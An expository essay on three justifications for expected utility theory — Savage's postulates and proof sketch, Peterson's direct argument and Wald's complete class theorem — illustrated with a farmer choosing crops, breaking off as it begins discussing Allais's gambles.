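# Three justifications for expected utility: Savage's theorem, Peterson's direct argument and the complete class theorem

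## Setting out the decision and the three starting points

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. She gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and multiplies this by the probability of the outcome. The sum of these products is the act's expected utility, and under the theory she should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all use this rule, but they justify it in very different ways.

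The statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximising expected utility from an agent's preferences among acts. The philosopher Martin Peterson derived it from probabilities and utilities that the agent already has. The third justification uses the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald: under certain conditions, an agent who avoids every policy that some alternative beats will act as if she maximised expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. A common objection to such arguments is that their assumptions already contain much of the conclusion, since an agent with a utility function, or with a complete ranking of everything she could do, already looks a good deal like an optimiser.

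### One field and two kinds of year

A farmer has one field and must sow it before she knows whether the year will be wet or dry. She can plant rice, sorghum, maize or barley. The table gives the utility of each harvest and the expected utility of each crop if a wet and a dry year are equally likely.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 5 |
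| Sorghum | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Maize | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Barley | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

The figure for maize is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, the highest of the four. In general, if P(s) is the probability of state s and u(f(s)) is the utility of what act f yields in that state, then

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states.

A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, here a wet or a dry year. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is what she ends up with given an act and a state, here a harvest. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory* that Savage's acts are formally just functions from states to outcomes, and that his states must not depend causally on what the agent does. The farmer's problem meets that condition, since planting rice does not cause rain.

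A preference ordering is a ranking of options by "at least as good as" that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the farmer can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Transitivity means that if she ranks maize at least as high as barley, and barley at least as high as rice, she ranks maize at least as high as rice.

One act dominates another if it is better in at least one state and worse in none. Maize at (7, 6) would dominate a weaker strain of maize at (7, 5), so the farmer could rule out the weaker strain without considering the weather. None of the four crops in the table dominates another, because in any pair one does better in a wet year and the other in a dry year. She therefore has to weigh a good harvest in one kind of year against a bad harvest in the other.

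### Why averaging needs an argument

Taking a probability-weighted average is only one way to weigh outcomes. Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A farmer who follows it plants maize whatever the odds, even at an 80% chance of a wet year, when the expected utility of rice is 8 and that of maize is 6.8. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* covers several more rules for an agent who has no probabilities, including maximax (choosing the act with the best possible outcome) and minimax regret (choosing the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best available outcome is smallest).

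The zeros in the table may accurately measure how bad a failed harvest is by itself, but that leaves open how much weight the failed harvest should get when the farmer evaluates a gamble. The objection that a farmer who also worries about the worst case counts the same harm twice therefore assumes what the argument was meant to show.

The most familiar defence of averaging appeals to the long run. If the farmer plants maize every year for a very long time, and the years are independent with even odds, the law of large numbers makes it overwhelmingly probable that her average utility per year will be close to 6.5, or close to 5 if she plants rice instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out three objections. First, people make many decisions only once or a handful of times, such as whom to marry or which career to follow, and it is unclear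 why the averages of an imaginary series should govern them. Second, the argument needs each trial to be independent of the others, both in its probabilities and in how much its prize adds to the total. A farmer who loses her land after one failed rice crop has no later years to average over. Third, even in an endless series the average is only very probably close to the expected utility, so the defence must assume that a high probability of doing well is what the agent should want.

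Savage, Peterson and Wald all offer reasons that apply to a single season.

### Two senses of "utility"

The idea of averaging something other than money goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 he considered a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet a pauper would be foolish to pay 9,000 for it, while a rich man might sensibly do so. Bernoulli explained that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. He therefore replaced the expected return with the expected utility of the return (Zappia 2026, *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*).

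Utility in Bernoulli's sense measures how much an outcome is worth to someone, and in principle one can find it out without asking about gambles. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes asking a person for the sum x at which her preference for $100 over x is exactly as strong as her preference for x over $0. If she answers $40, then $40 lies halfway between $0 and $100 in utility. For the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, the halfway point is instead the sum that she finds exactly as good as a lottery paying $0 or $100 with equal chances. Utility in their sense is a number that represents her preferences, including those among gambles.

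Fishburn stresses that Bernoulli's utility and von Neumann and Morgenstern's need not agree. They rank sure outcomes in the same order, but they can space them differently and so rank gambles differently. Suppose the farmer judges, by strength of preference alone, that the maize harvest of a dry year lies 60% of the way from the worst harvest to the best, but would not swap it for a gamble between the worst and the best unless the chance of the best were above 80%. On a scale from 0 to 10, its utility is 6 in Bernoulli's sense and 8 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. She would therefore decline to swap it for a gamble with a 70% chance of the best harvest, which has an expected utility of 7 on either scale. The rule implies that declining is a mistake if utility is a measure of value identified independently of risk, since 7 is more than 6, but not if utility only represents her preferences,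 since 7 is less than 8.

So on the first reading the rule is a strong demand, which someone has to justify to a cautious farmer. On the second reading the number 8 came from her attitude to this sort of gamble, and we can use the rule to criticise her only if that attitude doesn't fit her attitudes to other gambles.

The expected utility rule needs more than a ranking of the harvests. If every 10 in the table becomes 20 and the other numbers stay the same, the order of the harvests doesn't change, but at even odds rice and sorghum now come to 10 and beat maize at 6.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an example in which taking an umbrella wins by 5 to 4 under one set of utilities, but leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4 under another set that ranks the outcomes the same way. The rule requires a scale on which the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The zero and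 the unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature. For example, doubling every utility in the original table and adding 1 changes maize's expected utility from 6.5 to 14 and rice's from 5 to 11, so maize still beats rice.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get such a scale out of plain preferences. Their objects of preference are lotteries, which yield outcomes with known chances. A lottery may also have other lotteries as prizes, and the agent treats a compound lottery as equal to the simple one with the same overall chances. Write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", and pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that yields A with chance p and otherwise B. There are four axioms:

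1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are chances p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
4. Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every lottery C and every chance p strictly between 0 and 1.

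The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. In mathematical terms, it is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form au + b, with a greater than 0.

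Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that an agent would not risk any chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. Many people find this hard to accept when the terrible outcome is death and the gain is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* answers that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Fishburn thinks the axiom is needed mainly so that utilities can be real numbers, though he sees some common sense in it. Independence matters more to the case for expected utility. The argument for it is that the two mixtures have the same chance of ending in C, so the agent's opinion of C should not affect her choice between them.

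The theorem sets utilities by comparing harvests with lotteries. We set the utility of the best harvest in the farmer's table (rice in a wet year) at 10 and that of the worst (rice in a dry year) at 0. She then chooses between the maize harvest of a dry year for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best harvest and 1 − p of the worst. At p = 1 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0 she takes the maize. Given the axioms, she finds the two equally good at exactly one p in between. If that p is 0.6, the utility of the dry-year maize harvest is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If she answers 0.7 for the maize harvest of a wet year, its utility is 7.

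Now suppose she knows that the chance of a wet year is exactly one half, and compare maize with rice. Maize is an even lottery between two harvests. One is as good to her as a 0.7 chance of the best harvest, with the worst harvest otherwise, and the other is as good as a 0.6 chance. By independence, she can substitute these lotteries for the harvests, so maize is as good as a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 chance of the best harvest. Rice gives her a 0.5 chance. Independence also implies that she prefers the larger chance of the best harvest, so she must prefer maize. Multiplied by 10, these chances are the 6.5 and 5 in the table. Independence justifies the substitutions, and the averaging then follows from the arithmetic of compound chances.

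The 6 records the farmer's preference about a lottery, so it is a utility in the representing sense. The theorem does not show that 0.6 was the right answer for her to give, or that 6 measures how much better off she is with that harvest. It also assumes that the chances are already given. A marked wheel has such chances, but weather does not, at least not in the same way, because someone with good rainfall records must still decide how far to trust them and whether they apply to this year.

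### What each argument starts from

| Argument | Starting material | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savage's theorem | The agent's preferences among acts | Postulates about those preferences, including completeness and transitivity | There is a single probability function, and a utility function unique apart from zero and unit, such that she prefers acts with higher expected utility |
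| Peterson's direct argument | Probabilities of states and utilities of outcomes | Axioms about how the value of an act depends on these, including a fixed rate of exchange between equally probable states | The value of an act equals its expected utility |
| Complete class theorem | Utilities of outcomes, the chance of each observation in each state, and a set of policies | Within each state the agent averages utility over chance events; she avoids dominated policies; the set of policies meets some technical conditions | Every undominated policy maximises expected utility for at least one prior |

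A policy here is a rule that assigns an act, possibly randomised, to each observation, such as a forecast the farmer reads before she sows. A prior is her probability distribution over states before she observes anything.

The 6 for maize in a dry year plays a different part in each row. Savage would derive it, along with the probability of rain, from how the farmer ranks acts. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this the orthodox view, on which preference among uncertain acts is fundamental and the probabilities and utilities merely represent it. Peterson has to start with the 6, and needs it to have a meaning independent of the farmer's choices among risky crops. Wald's theorem also starts from the utilities, but it yields the probability of rain, usually as a range of priors that would all fit the policy.

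Peterson objects on practical grounds to the orthodox order, which starts from preferences over acts. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, a post by the LessWrong user lukeprog, quotes an example from his textbook in which a forty-year-old woman asks whether she should divorce her husband. A follower of Savage would have her work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then check them for consistency, but she would have to answer her own question in the first step. Peterson would have her start with the probabilities of the outcomes and how much she values each. That sounds like better advice, but it works only if she can put numbers on her values without consulting her attitudes to risk.

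### Chronology

- 1926: The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a derivation of both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Bradley credits him with the first axiomatic derivation of expected utility, though Ramsey never gave a full proof.
- 1937: The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet, and argued that a person whose odds break the laws of probability accepts bets that together lose for certain.
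- 1944: Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of utility. Their proof, as Fishburn notes, first appeared in the second edition of 1947.
- 1947 to 1950: Wald published complete class theorems for statistical decisions and gathered the theory into a book, *Statistical Decision Functions*.
- 1954: Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* supplied what Ramsey had only sketched, a rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together.
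- 2002 to 2017: Peterson published his first version in 2002 as *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility*. He followed it in 2004 with *From Outcomes to Acts*, which does without the independence axiom, and then with a monograph in 2008 and a textbook in 2009, whose second edition came out in 2017.

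## Constructing probabilities and utilities from preferences: Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities for an agent who already knows the chances. De Finetti derived probabilities from bets, but Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that such bets treat money as the measure of utility. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a single ranking of acts, building the probabilities first and then using them to build the utilities. According to Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Ramsey meant to find utilities first, using an event that the agent treats as an even chance, and then probabilities.

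### States, outcomes and every conceivable act

Savage's theory has a set S of states, a set X of outcomes and a preference ordering over acts, where an act is any function from S to X. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the year is wet. Outcomes are compared through constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The farmer prefers one harvest to another if and only if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

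"Any function" includes many acts she could not carry out. Four crops and two kinds of year give eight harvests, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to assign one harvest to a wet year and one to a dry year. She can carry out only four of them. One of the others would give her a wet year's rice harvest in a dry year. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, give an example with three available options, each with two possible outcomes, and four outcomes in all. A state specifies what every option would lead to, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and 4⁸ = 65,536 acts, of which 65,533 are merely conceivable. The agent has to rank them all. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, observe that Savage's proof needs every outcome to have a constant act, an assumption he never states. The next section covers objections to this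 assumption.

Savage's sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, so two kinds of year are not enough. Suppose that someone spins a pointer on a dial after the farmer has sown, and that each state specifies both the weather and the point where the pointer stops. A ticket is a sector of the dial, and it wins if the pointer stops there. We have to derive from the farmer's preferences that equal sectors are equally likely, rather than assume it.

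### The seven postulates

The notation f ≽ g means that the farmer ranks act f at least as high as act g, f ≻ g means that she prefers f to g, and f ∼ g means that she is indifferent between them. For an event A, the act fAh yields what f yields if A occurs and what h yields otherwise. For outcomes x and y, xAy is a bet on A that yields x if A occurs and y otherwise.

P1 (ordering): For all acts f, g and h, f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

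This is completeness and transitivity again, now for all acts. If the farmer ranks maize at least as high as barley, and barley at least as high as a bet that wins her a cow if the year is wet, then she ranks maize at least as high as the bet.

P2 (the sure-thing principle): fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAk ≽ gAk, for all acts f, g, h and k and every event A.

If two acts have the same outcomes outside an event A, those outcomes do not affect how the acts are ranked. Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with four bets on a race between three horses.

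| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if Horse C wins, and so do bets 3 and 4. If Horse C loses, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must therefore prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

Savage illustrates P2 with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would. The businessman concludes that he should buy it. As Pawitan and Lee remark, he compares only two acts, whereas P2 involves four, so the story illustrates dominance better than it illustrates P2. His reasoning does follow from P1 and P2 together, by an argument at the start of the proof.

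P3 (state-independent ranking of outcomes): if A is not null, then xAf ≽ yAf if and only if x ≽ y.

An event is null for the farmer if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in their outcomes when that event happens. She may think the event impossible, or she may not care what she gets if it does happen. Pawitan and Lee give the example of a man who does not care what happens to his wealth after he dies, so every event in which he dies is null for him. P3 means that if the farmer prefers five tonnes of grain to three, she prefers an act that yields five tonnes in dry years to one that yields three in dry years and is otherwise the same, unless dry years are null for her.

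P4 (prize-independent betting): if x ≻ y and v ≻ w, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if vAw ≽ vBw.

Suppose she would rather win a goat if the year is wet than win one with a ticket for a quarter of the dial. Then she would also rather win a cow, or $100, if the year is wet than with that ticket.

P5 (non-triviality): there are outcomes x and y such that x ≻ y.

Without this, an agent who doesn't care about anything would satisfy the other postulates, and her choices would not reveal any probabilities.

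Under P6 (fine divisibility of events), if f ≻ g, then for every outcome x one can divide S into finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ such that xAᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xAᵢg for every i.

Suppose the farmer prefers maize to barley, and let x be the loss of her farm. P6 requires that we can divide the dial into enough sectors, perhaps a million, that she would still prefer maize even if planting it meant losing the farm when the pointer stopped in one particular sector, whichever sector that is. She must also still prefer maize if planting barley would bring her a fortune when the pointer stopped in one small enough sector. P6 plays the same role as von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, and it also guarantees that there are small events to bet on.

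P7 (acts with infinitely many outcomes): if f ≽ g(s) given A for every state s in A, then f ≽ g given A; and if g(s) ≽ f given A for every s in A, then g ≽ f given A.

Here g(s) is the outcome of g in state s, treated as a constant act, and "given A" means that we compare the acts after making them identical outside A. For example, suppose a contract gives one sack of seed if the pointer stops in the first half of the dial, two sacks if it stops in the next quarter, three if it stops in the next eighth, and so on without end. If the farmer ranks planting maize at least as high as every amount the contract could give, then she ranks it at least as high as the contract. Fishburn uses a version with strict preference in the "if" part, which looks weaker, but shows that the two are equivalent when the other six postulates hold.

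### From preferences to probabilities

The proof begins with conditional preference. To find out whether the farmer prefers f to g given a wet year, we change the two acts so that they have the same outcomes in dry years, and see which she prefers. By P2, the answer does not depend on which outcomes they share in dry years. P1 and P2 together imply that her preferences given any event are complete and transitive.

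We can now reconstruct the businessman's reasoning. Suppose the farmer prefers new seed to old seed given a wet year and also given a dry year. If we replace the old seed's harvest with the new seed's in wet years only, the result is an improvement by her preference given a wet year. Replacing the dry-year harvest as well is another improvement, so by transitivity she prefers the new seed overall. The argument works for any finite number of events.

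Next we compare events by their probability. Given outcomes x and y with x ≻ y, we call A at least as probable as B if xAy ≽ xBy, that is, if she likes having the better prize depend on A at least as much as having it depend on B. P5 ensures that such a pair of outcomes exists, and P4 ensures that the comparison is the same whichever pair we use. P1 makes the comparison complete and transitive, and P3 ensures that no event is less probable than the impossible one.

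P2 makes the comparison additive. Let C be an event that cannot occur together with A or with B. The bets xAy and xBy both pay y if C occurs, so by P2 we can replace this y with x without changing their ranking. This turns them into bets on "A or C" and "B or C". So A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C".

These properties are not enough to give every event a numerical probability. Fishburn notes that every comparison derived from a numerical probability has them, but so do some comparisons that fit no probability. P6, together with P4, implies the additional property needed. If A is more probable than B, then S can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that B combined with any one of them is still less probable than A.

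With this property, Savage can cut any non-null event into two equally probable halves. He first splits it into two parts and a remainder, such that neither part is more probable than the other part and the remainder together. He then moves pieces of the remainder into the two parts while keeping this balance. At each step, what is left over is no more probable than what he has just moved. After infinitely many steps, the remainder is null and the parts are equally probable. Repeatedly halving S yields 2ⁿ equally probable events for any n.

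In the farmer's case the dial supplies these events. If it is divided into eight equal sectors and she doesn't mind which of the eight tickets carries a prize, the tickets are equally probable for her. Their probabilities add up to 1, so each ticket has probability 1/8, and by additivity any four together have probability 4/8 = 1/2. She is also indifferent between a prize if the year is wet and the same prize on four of the tickets, so P(wet) = 1/2.

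Most events will not match a whole number of tickets exactly. Suppose she also worries about locusts. For any number of equally probable tickets, we find the largest number of them for which she would not prefer getting the prize if one of those tickets is drawn to getting it if locusts come. The table shows what she would answer if her probability for locusts were 0.2.

| Tickets in all | Locusts are more probable than | Locusts are less probable than | Bounds on P(locusts) |
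| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 ticket | 2 tickets | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 32 | 6 tickets | 7 tickets | 0.1875 to 0.2188 |
| 128 | 25 tickets | 26 tickets | 0.1953 to 0.2031 |
| 1,024 | 204 tickets | 205 tickets | 0.1992 to 0.2002 |

With 2ⁿ tickets the bounds are 1/2ⁿ apart, so they converge to a single number as n grows, and Savage takes this number as the probability of the event. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, calls this step more or less the core of Savage's argument.

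We still have to check that the numbers behave like probabilities. If two events cannot occur together, and one is at least as probable as k tickets and the other as m tickets, then the event that one or the other occurs is at least as probable as k + m tickets. The upper bounds add up in the same way, so in the limit the probabilities add. A more probable event also gets a strictly larger number. If A is more probable than B, then by the property derived from P6 there is a non-null event C, incompatible with B, such that "B or C" is still less probable than A. C has a positive probability, because we can divide S into finitely many events, none more probable than C, and their probabilities sum to 1. Hence P(A) ≥ P(B) + P(C) > P(B).

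The construction also implies that for any event B and any number p between 0 and 1, some part of B has exactly p times the probability of B. The farmer can therefore bet on events of any probability, including 0.7.

### From probabilities to utilities

If expected utility is right, the farmer should be indifferent between any two acts that give every outcome the same probability. Savage has to derive this from the postulates. Denti calls the full proof "very tedious", so this is only a sketch. Let A and B be equally probable events that cannot both occur. Suppose one act yields x on A and y on B, another yields y on A and x on B, and the two agree elsewhere. If x ≻ y, the farmer is indifferent between the bets xAy and xBy, because A and B are equally probable. Both bets yield y outside A and B, and by P2 we can replace this y with the outcomes the two acts share there. So she is also indifferent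 between the acts. (If she is indifferent between x and y, the same conclusion follows from P3.) A finite series of such swaps turns any act with finitely many outcomes into any other with the same probabilities, though the events may first have to be cut into smaller pieces.

For the farmer, this means that planting maize is as good as a raffle in which tickets 1 to 4 yield the maize harvest of a wet year and tickets 5 to 8 yield that of a dry year. The weather matters to her only through the probability it gives each harvest.

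Every act with finitely many outcomes now corresponds to a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Since there are events of every probability, every such lottery also corresponds to some act. Her ranking of acts is then also a ranking of lotteries, and Savage shows that it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Completeness and transitivity come from P1, and continuity from P6.

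Independence is harder to prove. With P2 she can compare two acts given an event of probability 1/2, but we still have to show that she would rank the same two lotteries in the same order if she faced them outright. We divide the event into equally probable parts and repeat each lottery within every part. Acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good, so she must have the same preference given each part. Preferences given the parts combine, so this must also be her preference given the whole event. We can add or remove parts to get the same result for any two events whose probabilities are in a ratio of whole numbers. Savage uses P6 again to cover the other ratios.

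Savage then uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to derive the utilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a machine-checked proof of that theorem and of the uniqueness of its utility function, but does not cover Savage's construction of the probabilities.

We can now build the farmer's lotteries with the dial, divided into ten equally probable sectors. She finds the maize harvest of a wet year as good as a lottery that gives the best harvest on seven sectors and the worst on the other three, so its utility is 7 on the scale from 0 to 10. She finds the maize harvest of a dry year as good as a lottery that gives the best harvest on six sectors and the worst on the other four, so its utility is 6. With P(wet) = 1/2, the expected utilities are again 6.5 for maize and 5 for rice.

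The one half, which was a chance she knew in the previous section, now comes from her choices among bets, as do the 7 and the 6. If she prefers rice to maize after giving these answers, her preferences violate at least one of the postulates. The theorem does not determine which preference she should change.

An agent does not have to rank thousands of imaginary acts before she can use the result. Schmeidler and Wakker argue that if she is convinced that she could in principle extend her preferences to all the acts in accordance with the postulates, she may assess the probabilities and utilities directly. They describe a market vendor who can order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each and sell them at $2. In good weather he makes $50, and in bad weather he loses $50. He should order if

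p × u(+$50) + (1 − p) × u(−$50) > u($0),

where p is his probability of good weather. Suppose p is 0.6. If his utilities for gaining $50, breaking even and losing $50 are 1, 0 and −1, ordering has an expected utility of 0.2 and he should order. If losing $50 would hurt him twice as much as gaining $50 would please him, the figure is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 and he should not. This partly answers Peterson's complaint that Savage's method requires an agent to settle her question before she can begin. The vendor can work from simpler judgements, although what justifies the formula is still the full ranking that he could have made.

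### Infinitely many outcomes and the bound on utility

So far the proof has used only P1 to P6 and covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. These postulates are not enough to extend the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) prove that P7 does not follow from the other postulates, using a counterexample in which the states and the outcomes are both the positive integers. The odd numbers and the even numbers each have probability 1/2, and each individual number has probability 0. The agent ranks acts by taking the probability that the outcome exceeds a limit m, letting m grow without bound, and subtracting the probability of getting 1, the worst outcome.

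Let act f yield the number of the state. Its outcome exceeds any given limit with probability 1, so its value is 1. Let g yield the number of the state if it is even and 2 otherwise, which gives g a value of 1/2. An act that yields the same number in every state has a value of −1 if that number is 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore prefers f to g even though she prefers g to every number that f could give her, and P7 rules out this combination of preferences.

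P7 also limits how good or bad an outcome can be. If utility had no upper limit, there would be ever better outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, …, and an act f could yield x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome would add at least 1 to the expected utility of f, which would therefore be infinite. The act f is a version of the St Petersburg game, which prompted Bernoulli's work on utility. In that game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

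Now suppose we cap the prizes at some xₙ. The capped act has finitely many outcomes, and its expected utility exceeds the utility of any given outcome if n is large enough. By P7, f is at least as good as the capped act, so the agent prefers f to every outcome. Let g be f with x₁ replaced by something better. By the same reasoning, she prefers g to every outcome too. Since she prefers f to each outcome of g, P7 gives f ≽ g. Since she also prefers g to each outcome of f, P7 gives g ≽ f, so she must be indifferent between them. But g is better than f on an event with probability 1/2 and the same elsewhere, so she must prefer g. This contradiction shows that utility is bounded above, and a symmetric argument shows that it is bounded below.

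Fishburn reports that when Savage wrote his book, he believed the postulates allowed unbounded utility, and that the two of them discovered some years later, while working on a related theory, that they do not. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) especially thanked Fishburn among the readers who had pointed out errors.

The bound can rule out some familiar utility functions. Bernoulli proposed that a gambler's utility is the logarithm of his money. This function has no upper limit, so nobody who has it can satisfy all seven postulates if every sum of money is a possible outcome. The bound comes from the acts with infinitely many outcomes.

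Once utility is bounded, the rest of the extension works by approximation. We rescale utility to run from 0 to 1. If an act f is better than some outcome and worse than another, then by P6 some act with finitely many outcomes is exactly as good as f. We divide the utility scale into 100 equal steps and find the probability that the outcome of f falls in each. Savage uses P7 to show that the expected utility of the finite-outcome act lies between two sums, one with every outcome of f rounded down to the bottom of its step and one with every outcome rounded up to the top. These sums differ by at most 0.01, and with finer steps both approach the expected utility of f, so the two acts have the same expected utility. A separate argument shows that acts better than every outcome have expected utility 1 and acts worse than every outcome have expected utility 0.

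### What is unique

Savage's theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there are a probability function P on all events and a bounded utility function u such that f ≽ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g. P is the only probability function that matches her comparisons between events, because any other would also have to give each of the 2ⁿ equally probable events a probability of 1/2ⁿ and so would fall between the same bounds. The utility function u is unique once we choose its zero and unit. Both uniqueness results apply only to representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state.

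P is finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of finitely many incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. This may fail for infinitely many events. Schmeidler and Wakker give an example with the rational numbers between 0 and 1, in which the probability of an interval is its length. Each single number has probability 0. All these numbers can be written in an endless list, so their probabilities sum to 0 even though one of the numbers is certain to come up. Standard mathematical probability excludes such cases by requiring countable additivity, which extends the sum rule to endless lists of incompatible events. The example also shows that a probability can be divisible enough for P6 on a set of states that can be listed, contrary to Fishburn's remark that the set must be too large to list.

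Schmeidler and Wakker point out that maximising expected utility implies P1 to P4 and P7, but not P5 or P6, so the rationality postulates are not quite equivalent to expected utility maximisation. A maximiser violates P5 only if their utility is constant, and can violate P6 if, for example, their world has just two states.

### Dropping and weakening the postulates

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates. For more than sixty years, teachers and researchers had thought that the proof of Savage's theorem needed all seven. Hartmann misstated P5 and P6, but Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the wording and noted that Hartmann's proof needs neither of them. Harju and colleagues showed that P3 is the only redundant postulate.

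Their counterexample to P4 shows how it differs from P3. An agent values the worst of three outcomes at 0 and the best at 3. The middle one is worth 1 to her in the first half of the states and 2 in the second half, and the halves are equally probable. She ranks the outcomes in the same order in every state, as P3 requires. If the prize is the best outcome and the alternative is the worst, a bet on either half is worth 1.5 to her. If the prize is the middle outcome instead, a bet on the first half is worth 0.5 and a bet on the second is worth 1. The second half then looks more probable, but only for that prize.

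Gaifman and Liu remove two of Savage's background assumptions. Savage's method of halving events works only if the set of events includes the union of every infinite sequence of events. Savage found it odd to require this while letting probabilities be only finitely additive, but he saw no other way. Gaifman and Liu construct the probabilities without this requirement. They also show that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to assign a utility to every outcome that some act yields on a non-null event.

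Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, simplify the proof. They consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, so they do not need P7, and utility can be unbounded, as in their example where the outcomes are all the rational numbers and each number is its own utility. They keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first is that there is no infinite sequence of incompatible, equally probable events that are not null. The second, which they call solvability, is that if an act is worse than another act g but becomes better than g when we improve its outcome on an event B, then there is some part of B on which the same improvement makes it exactly as good as g. Both conditions follow from Savage's assumptions.

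To find probabilities, they take a small event as a unit and cut equally probable copies of it out of S until the remainder is less probable than the unit. If there are n copies, and an event E is more probable than k of them together but no more probable than k + 1, then P(E) lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. For example, if there are 12 copies and locusts are more probable than two of them together but less probable than three, the probability of locusts lies between 2/13 and 3/12, or about 0.15 and 0.25. Smaller units give tighter bounds, and the method doesn't require exact halving.

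They then go straight to expected utility without turning acts into lotteries. In the farmer's case, solvability guarantees that the wet states contain a part V such that, given a wet year, she is indifferent between the maize harvest and getting the best harvest in V and the worst in the remaining wet states. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove that the ratio P(V)/P(wet) must be the 0.7 she gave when the choice did not depend on the weather. We can cut S into many equally probable pieces and make the same exchange in each. The ratio is the same in every piece, and together the pieces make up the original exchange, so the ratio in each must be 0.7. They extend the result to any event by using such pieces to approximate the event ever more closely.

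So P(V) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The same exchange for dry years adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the probability of the best harvest. P2 implies that neither exchange changes how good the act is. Planting maize is therefore as good as a 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 chance of the best harvest, the same figure as under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The farmer prefers this to the 0.5 chance that rice gives her.

The weaker conditions also allow some cases that Savage's theorem excludes, such as a world in which every probability is a rational number. A finite set of equally probable states also qualifies, but only if the agent distinguishes no more than two levels of outcome. With three levels, solvability would require her to divide an event that has no smaller parts. So a farmer who recognises only wet and dry years but distinguishes good, middling and failed harvests still needs the dial.

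## Testing Savage's postulates

Savage's theorem persuades only people who accept its premises. Critics mostly object to P2, to the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and to the requirement that the agent rank a huge number of acts and events.

### Allais's gambles

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage two hypothetical choices during a lunch break, and that Savage's answers violated P2. Savage later presented the choices as a lottery in which the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

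| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
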